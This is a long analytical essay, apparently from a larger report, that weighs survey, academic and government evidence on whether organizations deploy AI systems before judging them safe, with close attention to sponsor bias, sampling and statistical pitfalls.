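Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials, showing that such fraud is possible. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study that looked for AI respondents on real panels. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed non-human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses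 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for this study, two of its employees were among the researchers, and the participants had high approval ratings. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, but one of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

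Human dishonesty is probably still the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people trading Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook, and supposed bots that turned out to be people abroad with poor English. Asking respondents to be honest is unlikely to stop either kind of fraud, because instructions not to use AI had comparatively little effect in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on survey respondents.

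None of these studies tested a panel of senior executives, so we can't infer from them what share of TrendAI's 3,700 respondents or EY's 500 were genuine. The studies are still a reason to ask how a survey firm verified its respondents.

### What leaders and builders know

Even genuine executives may not know the answer. In Monte Carlo's survey, leaders reported documented release criteria more often than builders did (58% versus 46%). The gap is only limited evidence that leaders were mistaken. With 130 random respondents in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be 12 points, as large as the gap, and an uneven split would make it larger. The leaders and builders may also have worked at different companies.

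If the gap is real, some leaders may have approved a document that never reached the engineers, or counted a general AI policy as release criteria. Some engineers may never have looked for the criteria. The engineers' answer is more worrying, because they won't delay a release over criteria they don't know about. Leaders are better placed to answer other questions. For example, an engineer may not know that the head of risk signed a note accepting a known fault.

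EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) tested executives' knowledge more directly. EY surveyed 975 top executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, all with some responsibility for AI. It asked them to identify suitable controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, and an executive who fails such a test may have a capable deputy. Even so, someone who can't tell which control fits a risk is a doubtful source on whether the company's controls are complete.

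Almost all of the same executives (99%) also reported that their companies had losses from AI risks, and EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. It is hard to know how many had looked up their company's losses before answering.

Answers also depend on the respondent's job. An earlier round of EY's survey, *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), found that 18% of chief executives said their organization had strong controls for fairness and bias in AI, compared with an average of 33% for top executives. Unless the chief executives worked at companies with weaker controls, the difference comes from how people in different jobs judge similar situations. A survey with more chief executives would have reported weaker controls even if the companies were the same.

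Allen reports that 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey didn't know whether their business used AI, which is a much easier question than whether anyone had objected to a launch. A researcher could check how reliable respondents' answers are by asking a leader and a builder at each company whether anyone had assessed the safety of a particular release. If the two disagreed, one of them would be wrong, so disagreement at 40% of companies would mean that at least 20% of all the answers were wrong.

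### Candor and the list experiment

A respondent who knows the answer may also hide it to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Anonymity helps, but an executive may not trust that the survey is really anonymous.

However, the answer that makes a company look good can change. Allen suggests that companies may have been reluctant to report AI use soon after ChatGPT appeared, when they were worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. A technology executive who says that the company puts speed before exhaustive vetting may likewise be boasting. The bias could raise the number who say they move fast and lower the number who say they overrode the head of risk.

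A list experiment can reduce the bias by letting respondents admit something without saying so directly. The researcher randomly divides executives into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements about the past year:

- We changed our main cloud provider.
- We opened an office in another country.
- We increased our spending on AI.
- We hired a new head of security.

The other group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "We launched an AI system despite an unresolved safety objection." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true, so if an executive answers "three", no one can tell whether the fifth is one of them.

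Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their averages should come from the fifth statement. If the group with four statements averages 1.90 and the group with five averages 2.05, the difference of 0.15 means that about 15% of companies launched despite an objection. If only 8% had admitted this when asked directly, nearly half of the respondents at those companies had not disclosed it.

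The method needs a lot of respondents, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts within each group have a standard deviation of 1, an experiment with 500 people per group has a margin of

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, so the 15% could be anything from 3% to 27%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 9,600 executives, compared with 600 for a direct question. Few surveys of business leaders are that large.

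Careless respondents also inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random average 2 when the choices run from 0 to 4, but 2.5 when they run from 0 to 5. If a tenth of the sample does this, the estimate rises by 5 percentage points, even if no company overrode anyone. Adding an obviously false fifth statement to the shorter list, such as "We moved our headquarters to Antarctica", fixes this error because both groups then choose from the same numbers. It doesn't correct for executives who never heard of the objection and so honestly leave it out of their count.

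## Whether sponsors' interests shape the results

The company that pays for a survey decides what to ask and what to publish, so the results can mislead even when real executives answer honestly. Most sponsors of the main surveys on early deployment sell something that a worried reader might buy. TrendAI sells a security platform for AI systems. ISACA used the release that previewed its poll to advertise three new credentials, in AI auditing, AI security management and AI risk management. The testing company QualiZeal worked with the analyst firm HFS Research on *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE*, a survey of 101 US quality and technology leaders. "QE" is quality engineering, or checking that software does what it should.

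| Sponsor | What it sells | A prominent result |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Security software | 67% felt pressured to approve AI |
| Monte Carlo | Monitoring for AI agents | 64% deployed agents faster than teams felt prepared to support |
| QualiZeal | Testing of software and AI | 15% have a purpose-built way of testing AI |
| EY | Advice, including on AI governance | 47% of companies with agents bypassed governance to meet a deadline |
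| ISACA | Courses and credentials | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system |
| Workato | Automation software | 6% fully trust agents with core processes |

### Influence without invented data

A sponsor first chooses a survey's topic. None of the results in the table counts launches canceled over safety objections, and a company that sells monitoring has little commercial reason to ask about them. So even if every published figure is correct, readers learn more about hurried launches than about canceled ones.

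The wording of the answer options can also favor a product. When HFS asked which testing methods companies use, it described adapted test automation as "not purpose-built for AI", monitoring tools as not validating behavior, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as ad hoc and not systematic. It attached no such drawback to the option "dedicated AI validation or assurance platform". A company that red-teams its systems on a strict schedule would have had no accurate answer to choose.

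Survey respondents can have interests too. People who run testing departments know how their companies test AI, but many would also like a bigger budget. In the HFS survey, only 24% said their budget and staff had fully kept pace with their new duties. ISACA's respondents, who include auditors and security specialists, have a similar interest in more auditing and security.

Choosing which results to publish can have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose a sponsor asks 20 questions about problems with AI, and the shares reporting each problem are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The average is 50%, but if the sponsor publishes only the five highest, readers see an average of about 86%. ISACA's preview of "select findings" left out the rise in formal AI policies, one of the poll's most encouraging results. A preview has to leave something out, and ISACA published the rise later, but journalists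 at the security conference where it released the preview had only the gloomier selection.

A survey's headline is written last, and many people read nothing else. ISACA's headline was that organizations are deploying AI faster than they can govern it. The preview's results cover oversight, disclosure and incident response at one point in time. They support the claim that many organizations have a governance gap, but they don't compare the speed of deployment with the speed of governance.

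### What QualiZeal's tables allow

Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (November 2026) publicized the HFS survey. Both percentages match the survey's tables. But another 36% of respondents had made minor adaptations to their testing for AI, 34% recognized that AI needs a different approach but had not put one into practice, and 16% applied their existing methods unchanged.

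Only 3% of respondents said they did not validate how their AI behaves in production, so a sponsor that wanted to reassure its customers could have announced that 97% of enterprises check it. That headline would also mislead, because the checks included manual review of samples (73%) and waiting for user feedback and incident reports (49%), and only 46% of respondents measured safety and resistance to attack.

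HFS Research writes that 37% of enterprises run AI in production "with no named function accountable for quality", another widely quoted figure but one with a weaker basis. It got the 37% by adding the 29% who said several teams share ownership to the 8% who said nobody is clearly accountable. But when teams share ownership, each may answer for its own systems.

The question also went to all 101 respondents, only 57% of whom had generative AI in production. Deccan Chronicle nevertheless reports the 37% without a named owner as a share of enterprises running AI in production. Among respondents with generative AI in production, the share could in theory be anything from zero, if all of them had a named owner, to about 65%, if everyone without a named owner was in this group.

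In its commentary, HFS also approves of only one answer to the ownership question, which is that the quality engineering function owns AI quality. This is the case in 15% of companies, and HFS describes the other 85% as having "distributed, ignored, or misdirected accountability". The invented bank, where the head of risk decides whether the agent may go live, would be among the 85%. QualiZeal's business is quality engineering, and HFS advises companies to fund that work properly or outsource it. In its recommendations, however, HFS also accepts a risk or governance team as the owner.

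The sample is also small. Each respondent accounts for about one percentage point, and even if the sample were random, the 15% with purpose-built testing would have a margin of error of 7 points. But HFS published its questions, answer options and results, so readers can find these problems themselves, which is harder with most of the other sponsors' surveys.

### The Movchan survey

The Movchan Agency is a UK public relations firm that promotes technology companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported the agency's finding that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent on safety concerns in internal meetings. 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity in their company.

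The survey item was broader than the headline. It asked about keeping quiet over a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. An engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets train times wrong would count. Suppose that 40% of workers had kept quiet about safety, 45% about capability and 45% about accuracy, and that the three were independent. The share who had kept quiet about at least one would be

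1 − (0.60 × 0.55 × 0.55) ≈ 82%.

So given this result, fewer than half of the workers could have stayed silent about safety. The web address of Movchan's post also mentions only safety concerns, which suggests the agency narrowed the claim before any journalist did.

Silence in a meeting is also different from early deployment, because a company that hears no objections may launch sincerely believing that its staff are satisfied. If such silence is common, surveys that count overridden objections would miss some launches that employees thought unsafe.

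The weight the 82% deserves depends on how many people answered and how Movchan found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers who train models or marketing staff at a start-up. People with a grievance may also be more likely to reply. If 30% of workers had stayed silent, and 20% of those workers replied to an invitation compared with 2% of everyone else, about 81% of respondents would report having stayed silent. A claim about the whole industry therefore needs a documented sample.

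Movchan has particular reason to provide one. Three months earlier, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had revealed that the agency pitched stories to journalists under the names of publicists who did not exist. One headshot still had the watermark of a website that generates faces, according to *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), a summary by PRSA, the US public relations society.

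The founder, Nadya Movchan, said the agency had trouble with its email domain a few months earlier and bought replacement mailboxes, which the vendor supplied with names and pictures. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that journalists found such pitches from 2025, so the practice was older than her account implies. Movchan promised it would not happen again. The clients reportedly knew nothing about it, and Tech.eu's reporter had also received many legitimate pitches from the agency.

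None of this is evidence that Movchan invented survey respondents, but journalists who had received emails from fictional publicists could reasonably ask for proof that the AI workers were real. The agency's interest also differs from that of TrendAI, a security company that benefits if readers worry about security. A publicity firm needs a surprising result more than a frightening one, because it benefits from any attention the survey gets.

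### Two announcements of one survey

TrendAI announced its survey in Australia a day after announcing it in the United States. The two releases give different figures or different groups for what appear to be the same findings.

| Finding | US release | Australian release |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI will significantly improve cyber defense in the short term | 48% | 44% |
| Cannot observe or audit their AI agents | 31%, no subgroup named | 31% of business decision makers worldwide |
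| Support "kill switches" | Around 40% | Up to 54% of Australian respondents |
| Unsure about "kill switches" | Nearly half | Nearly half |

The difference between 48% and 44% is puzzling because TrendAI introduces the lower figure with a remark about confidence "globally". The 44% may be an Australian result that an editor put into a paragraph adapted from the American text. It may also come from only one of the survey's two groups, business and IT decision makers. Or it could be a copying error, since 44% is also the American figure for concern about agents accessing sensitive data.

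If 54% of Australians supported kill switches and nearly half were unsure, almost nobody was opposed. The two figures probably describe different groups. The phrase "up to" suggests that TrendAI had separate results for business and IT respondents and quoted the higher one, so "nearly half" may describe the other group or respondents worldwide.

The missing subgroup matters more. IT staff are more likely to know what monitoring exists, so leaving them out could make the problem look larger. For example, suppose the 31% figure applied only to business respondents, half of the sample worked in IT, and 15% of those IT staff could not observe or audit their agents. The figure for everyone would then be 23%.

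These discrepancies look more like hurried editing than manipulation, and they don't all favor TrendAI's products. The treatment of AI policies is more troubling. In the American release, TrendAI argues that governance maturity "remains low" because only a minority of organizations have comprehensive AI policies. Most Australian organizations have such policies, but the Australian release still concludes that governance maturity is low, this time because more than 40% report unclear regulation and a lack of internal policy as barriers. Each argument is defensible on its own, but together they suggest that the company would have drawn the same conclusion from a wide range of results. Its managing director for the region adds that the research shows the importance of "working with trusted partners".

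### A sponsor whose survey found caution

Workato sells automation, yet the best-known result of its survey with Harvard Business Review Analytic Services is that few leaders trust agents with core processes. This suggests that vendors don't always exaggerate how reckless organizations are.

The finding still suits Workato. Kulp observes that the company has an interest in pitching orchestration, the coordination of specialized agents, as a solution to the problems respondents described. Distrust helps sell such a product as long as customers still want agents, and the survey found that they did. Among respondents, 86% said their companies planned to invest more in agentic AI over the next two years, and Fortune (2025) reports that 72% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Workato could truthfully have led with either of these numbers or with the one on distrust.

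Sponsors' commercial interests can bias survey results in either direction. TrendAI benefits if readers think companies are rushing to deploy AI, and Workato benefits if they think companies are eager to deploy it but stuck. Readers therefore can't correct a count of alarming surveys by subtracting a fixed amount for sponsorship.

### Sponsorship in medicine, and errors in cybercrime surveys

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, combined papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to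 1.51). If 60% of the other studies reported favorable effectiveness results, about 76% of the industry-funded ones would.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies were on average about as well designed as the others, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83). A survey report can have the same problem if its data are sound but its headline exaggerates them.

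The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI surveys, but its size may not. Medical trials usually follow a written protocol, and many are registered and peer-reviewed. A commissioned survey of executives may have none of these protections, which gives its sponsor more freedom to shape the results. But drug companies may fund trials of treatments they already expect to work, so part of the 1.27 may not be bias. The ratio describes how often studies had favorable results, not how large those results were, so dividing TrendAI's 67% by 1.27 would be meaningless.

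Cybercrime surveys are closer in subject. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain how a few answers can dominate an estimate of financial losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who falsely reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Honest errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

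Florêncio and Herley's paper is evidence about how fragile survey estimates can be, but it doesn't address funding bias because they did not compare sponsored surveys with independent ones. This fragility matters for EY's estimate that companies lost an average of $4.4 million to AI risks. If EY took a simple average across its 975 executives, one who overstated a loss by $1 billion would have raised the average by about $1 million. The same executive could change a percentage by only about 0.1 percentage points. The surveys' percentages are therefore much less affected by one extreme answer, though many false answers can still inflate them.

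### Why an interested source can still be right

Defenders of commissioned surveys can reply that these are often the most recent evidence available. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but not whether they overruled their head of risk to deploy it. Academic studies take longer, and agents are spreading so quickly that answers from two years ago may be out of date. A vendor may also know better than an outsider which questions to ask. For example, engineers who regularly repair failing agents have good reason to ask whether customers can switch theirs off.

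Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because academics and journalists also benefit from striking results. A sponsor with an interest in the results may still produce an accurate survey, just as a company that sells smoke alarms may accurately survey house fires.

This reply is right that a sponsor's interest does not make a result false, but it does affect how much a worrying result should change someone's mind. In the earlier example, one worrying survey raised the probability that early deployment is common from 50% to 67%, because a worrying result was twice as likely if early deployment is common as if it is rare. Suppose those two chances were 60% and 30%, and the sponsor's choice of questions and headline turns half of the surveys that would have been reassuring into worrying ones. The chances become 80% and 65%, and the same result raises the probability from 50% to only 55%.

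A result that goes against the sponsor's interest would be stronger evidence. EY's finding that half of technology leaders had governance or ethics leaders with full authority to halt unsafe projects may be an example, because a company with strong internal controls needs less outside advice.

### What a sponsor should publish

Pollsters already have rules that would settle many of these questions. AAPOR's code of ethics asks researchers to disclose who paid for a survey, who conducted it, the exact wording of the questions, how they found the respondents and when they collected the answers. The British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, also requires its members to publish tables of results. For a survey on early deployment, a reader should look for:

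1. The questionnaire, with every answer option and the order of the questions. It would show whether TrendAI's "extreme" concerns and their overriding were one answer or two.
2. Full tables, with the number of people behind each percentage. These would explain whether the 31% who can't observe their agents are business respondents or everyone.
3. The source of the sample, including any panel company, how it checked job titles and whether several people came from one employer. Naming the research firm is only a start. TrendAI names Sapio Research in its Australian release but not in its American one.
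4. The dates on which respondents answered. HFS dates its data to June 2026, five months before the press coverage, and a reader could otherwise mistake its results for November's.
5. The questions whose results the sponsor did not publish. AAPOR's rules mainly concern the results that a researcher reports, so a sponsor could follow them and still keep reassuring answers to itself. Depositing the questionnaire with a third party before the survey begins, as medical researchers do when they register a trial, would let outsiders count what is missing.

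## What academic studies and government records find

If people with no AI controls to sell report the same alarming results, sponsorship becomes a weaker explanation for them. University researchers have for years interviewed people who build AI in industry, and governments collect data on specific safeguards, such as whether a hospital has checked a model for bias. Data on safeguards reflect behavior more directly than a manager's report of feeling pressured, although organizations are still reporting on themselves.

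### Too little time to test

Deng and colleagues provide the broadest review of the academic research. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies with evidence from people who work on AI in industry. This left 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on "responsible AI", a broad label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

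More than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development. According to practitioners, product teams set the timetable and often left so little time for evaluation that checks for bias stayed superficial. Company leaders frequently resisted responsible-AI work when it would have cost money or delayed a launch. Few companies have boards that review AI systems, and those boards often lack clear authority.

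Suppose the invented bank's testers had time for only 500 of their 10,000 test conversations. If the agent leaked data once in every 1,000 conversations, ten times the bank's limit, the full test would almost certainly reveal the fault, but the short test would have only a 39% chance of doing so. Launching the agent after the short test would be early deployment, because the bank would not have judged it safe under its own rules. Of the five situations, this one is closest to the agent that nobody tested. It involves no override, because nobody has found a fault to object to.

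The count of 120 studies doesn't measure how many companies behave this way. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and one participant's account can be enough for a study to mention the problem. If only 5% of practitioners had experienced it, the chance that at least one of 27 had done so would be

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%,

which is about the share of studies that mention it. The real share of practitioners is probably much higher than 5%, because Deng and colleagues call the lack of organizational support perhaps the most salient challenge in the whole literature. But the number of studies can't tell us how much higher.

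The review also finds progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised and often began only after someone outside the company had complained. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures, dedicated staff and checks that start while a team is still defining the problem. ISACA's poll shows a similar trend, with a rise in formal AI policies.

Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say generative AI is under-studied and call for research inside the leading AI developers. The review therefore says little about AI agents, which several of the commissioned surveys cover. It is also mainly about Western companies. Of the 161 studies, 130 had participants in the United States and only nine had participants in Asia.

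The people who wrote the review also have interests in what it finds. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. Microsoft sells AI, so it has little to gain from the finding that companies neglect safety work. But researchers who specialize in responsible AI may benefit if people think the field needs more money and staff.

Some objections never arise because nobody asks the people who would make them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most of the questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, so the answers are more concrete than opinions about AI in general. Companies mainly consulted people for commercial reasons, such as making the product more valuable to customers or complying with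 the law. For example, a lender that consults only its customers about a loan-scoring model won't hear from the applicants it has turned down, so it could launch an unfair model without overriding anyone's objections.

### Product managers and the power to delay

Product managers decide what a software team builds and in what order. Engineers and ethics specialists often see them as gatekeepers who can stop a release. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) examined how product managers see their own role. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in several countries through the panel company Prolific. Only 49% of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and another 24% worked in product marketing.

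Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that business pressures such as speed to market were a challenge to using AI responsibly. The average was 3.65, between "neutral" and "agree". Discomfort about raising issues averaged 2.92, and concern about being labeled a troublemaker averaged 2.59. These respondents saw business pressure as a bigger obstacle than fear of speaking up. This appears to conflict with the Movchan Agency's survey, in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern, though the two surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents.

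We can't convert an average of 3.65 into a percentage and compare it with TrendAI's 67%. That average could come from about a third of respondents answering 5 and the rest 3, or from 88% answering 4 and the rest 1. The item also concerned any responsible use of generative AI, including routine tasks like writing emails. A respondent could feel pressed to produce marketing copy quickly without having any part in releasing an AI system.

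Only 19% of respondents said their organization had clear incentives for using generative AI responsibly. One interviewee said promotions were closely tied to shipping products. Respondents who named a lack of incentives as a challenge reported more business pressure than the others (4.03 versus 3.43). But this comparison doesn't show that better incentives would relieve the pressure, because people who feel pressure may be more likely to notice that nobody rewards them for caution.

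Two of the survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. On a question about challenges that allowed several answers, 232 respondents said they faced a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, and 83 (27%) ticked "none". These add up to 315, which is 12 more than the number of respondents, so either at least 12 people ticked both answers or one of the figures is wrong. Academic studies can have careless respondents or errors too, but readers can find this problem because the researchers published the questionnaire and the results.

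The interviews are more informative about releases. When the researchers asked what teams did to use generative AI responsibly, virtually all the answers were small steps, such as checking output or keeping private data out of the model. Delaying a product was not a usual answer. Smith and colleagues suggest that product managers may rarely have an opportunity to do so, may not recognize one, or may not feel able to act on it. They conclude that product managers are better described as guardrails, who uphold standards their leaders set, than as gatekeepers.

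People well placed to see delays hardly mentioned any, which counts somewhat against the view that most organizations hold back. However, a manager who postponed a launch because the product was unreliable might not think of that as a responsible-AI measure. The study mainly documents pressure and incomplete controls, and doesn't establish how many products organizations released after somebody had judged them unsafe.

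### Hospitals that check their models

The best figures on an actual safeguard come from American hospitals. Many use predictive AI, models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of readmission or of missing an appointment. The American Hospital Association asks about these models in a survey partly funded by the US health department. The association invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part, and the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology usually answers.

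In 2024, 2,253 hospitals responded, or 51% of the relevant group, compared with about 10% for the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI. The analysts also gave more weight to the kinds of hospitals that were less likely to reply. Weighting can correct for a shortage of small or rural hospitals, but not for any tendency of careless hospitals of every size to ignore the survey.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Its results on checks of the AI come from 1,587 of the hospitals that used it.

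| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | Apparently no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

The last column is calculated by subtracting the other answers, so rounding affects it. Few hospitals reported skipping a check altogether. Even if every hospital that answered "don't know" had checked no models, the share that checked none would be 18% for accuracy and 26% for bias.

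These figures may overstate how often individual models were checked. A hospital that checked 11 of its 20 models would count as having checked most of them, with nine left unchecked. Some of those nine may only predict which patients will miss an appointment, but the survey results don't separate such models from those that recommend treatment.

A hospital that uses a model without checking it is relying on its supplier, like the bank that relied on a brochure. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Local checks matter because a model that works well at a city hospital can be less accurate at a rural one with older patients, even if the supplier tested it thoroughly on other hospitals' patients.

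It is less clear when hospitals made these checks. Chang and colleagues interpret the latest figures as a trend toward more thorough evaluation of *deployed* models, so some hospitals may have first checked a model after launching it. Those hospitals would have deployed the model before judging it safe, unless they had accepted the supplier's evidence as sufficient. If hospitals answered correctly, at most 82%, the share that checked accuracy, checked any model locally before using it.

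Hospitals' checks of their models are quickly becoming more thorough. The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share that checked at least a few models barely changed, so the gains apparently came from hospitals that already made some checks and extended them to more of their models.

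Other reports on the same survey are more negative. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, whose researcher Paige Nong led an analysis of the 2023 data, announced that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and less than half, 44%, evaluated them for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported the same numbers and specified that the hospitals had used their own data.

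For the same year, however, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals checked accuracy and 73% checked bias, including hospitals that checked only a few models. The Minnesota figures are close to the shares that checked all or most models, so the Minnesota analysis probably used a stricter definition. Both definitions are reasonable, and neither group of researchers was selling anything, but the choice of definition changes the share of hospitals without a bias check from 27% to 56%.

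### A deadline for federal agencies

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also requires them to provide information about waivers, which exempt a system from particular safeguards. A separate OMB memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. These include testing the system before deployment, assessing its likely impact, monitoring it for harm, training the staff who use it and giving people a way to appeal.

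These rules define "ready" much more specifically than a survey can. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the system.

BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) reports that OMB gave agencies an extra year to bring 206 systems into line with an earlier version of the rules, after the agencies cited difficulties with independent evaluations, emerging risks and impact assessments. An extension is official permission to leave a safeguard incomplete for a time. A system missing an appeals process had a governance gap, while one that nobody had properly evaluated was closer to the bank's untested agent. Nobody secretly broke the rules in either case, because the agency had explained the problem and OMB had agreed to the delay.

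FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the 2026 deadline passed. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with their published inventories.

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the information on risk practices for its 90 deployed high-impact systems. It moved four others out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage.
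- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that did not meet the standards.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one high-impact system in use that did not yet meet all the requirements.
- NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper guardrails. Its own inventory listed the monitoring arrangements as still in progress and the independent review as not completed.
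- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs.

NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency had incomplete controls. NASA's lack of an independent review may be more serious than a missing document, because a reviewer might have found the system unsafe. The inventories don't show that anyone had judged these systems unsafe before release.

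The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and Labor are some of the best available evidence that organizations sometimes stop using AI because safeguards are missing. Commissioned surveys rarely count such cases. But these agencies acted under a legal deadline, after the systems were already in use. A private company without a deadline might have kept using them. Veterans Affairs may also have retired some of its four systems for reasons unrelated to the rules.

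Even a system that clearly lacked a required test in April 2026 may have been judged safe when it was launched. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since late March 2024. An agency that launched a chatbot in 2022 might have judged it safe by that year's standards. Leaving it in use without the new test could be negligent, but whether it was deployed early depends on the agency's judgment at launch.

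### What a blank can mean

The 2025 inventory contains no statement on testing for 318 of its 445 high-impact systems, but this doesn't mean that 71% went into use untested, because the inventory also lists systems that are not in use. According to Government Executive (2026), Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445. If the department's April update covered the same systems, only about 94 of the 215 had been deployed, and the other 121 or so were not yet in use or no longer in use. An agency can't have skipped a pre-deployment test for a system that it is still building. FedScoop reports that most of the listed systems across the government were still in pilots or earlier stages.

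Agencies also decide which systems the rules cover. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 110 systems that fell into categories presumed to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. These are separate from the 445 high-impact systems, so agencies exempted a fifth of the 555 systems that were either high-impact or presumed to be.

Some of these decisions are easy to defend. In April, the Department of Energy reclassified two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. An office assistant that drafts memos probably doesn't need an appeals process. But reclassification also removes the obligation to test, which gives an agency about to miss a deadline a reason to reclassify. An outsider would have to know what a system does to tell whether the agency reclassified it because it isn't high-impact or to avoid testing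 it.

Waivers should be more transparent, because the agency admits that it is skipping a required practice. FedScoop found hardly any. In one, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for past lessons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department thereby accepted, on record, whatever risk the review would have addressed, which was probably small. Waivers may be scarce because agencies complied with the rules, reclassified the difficult systems, or were late with their paperwork.

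Past inventories were often unreliable too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some didn't record whether a system was in use. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools creates a similar problem for private employers. An employer that uses a covered tool must get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring, and in practice the employer is the first to decide whether its tool does. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer skipped the audit, failed to publish it, decided that the law didn't apply, or doesn't use such a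 tool.

Suppose ten of 100 employers use a tool that the law covers. Eight of them obtain an audit, and six of those publish it. A researcher who searched all 100 employers' websites would find no audit on 94 of them, although only two employers used a covered tool without an audit. The researcher could count published audits accurately and still be unable to estimate how many tools went into use unaudited.

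### Agreement with the commissioned surveys

The academic research and the commissioned surveys both report pressure to deploy. Practitioners in many countries and companies told researchers about short deadlines and resistance to delays years before TrendAI's survey. This makes it unlikely that security vendors invented the problem, though it doesn't confirm any particular percentage. Both kinds of research may also overrepresent people who are frustrated at work, since they may be more willing to talk to an interviewer or fill in a questionnaire.

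Nearly all hospitals, like nearly all respondents to QualiZeal's survey with HFS Research, check their AI in some way after launch, but far fewer check it thoroughly. About 3% of hospitals apparently did no evaluation or monitoring after launch, and 3% of survey respondents did not check how their AI behaves in production. The two sources are therefore more alike than the survey's headline figure, the 15% with purpose-built AI testing, would suggest.

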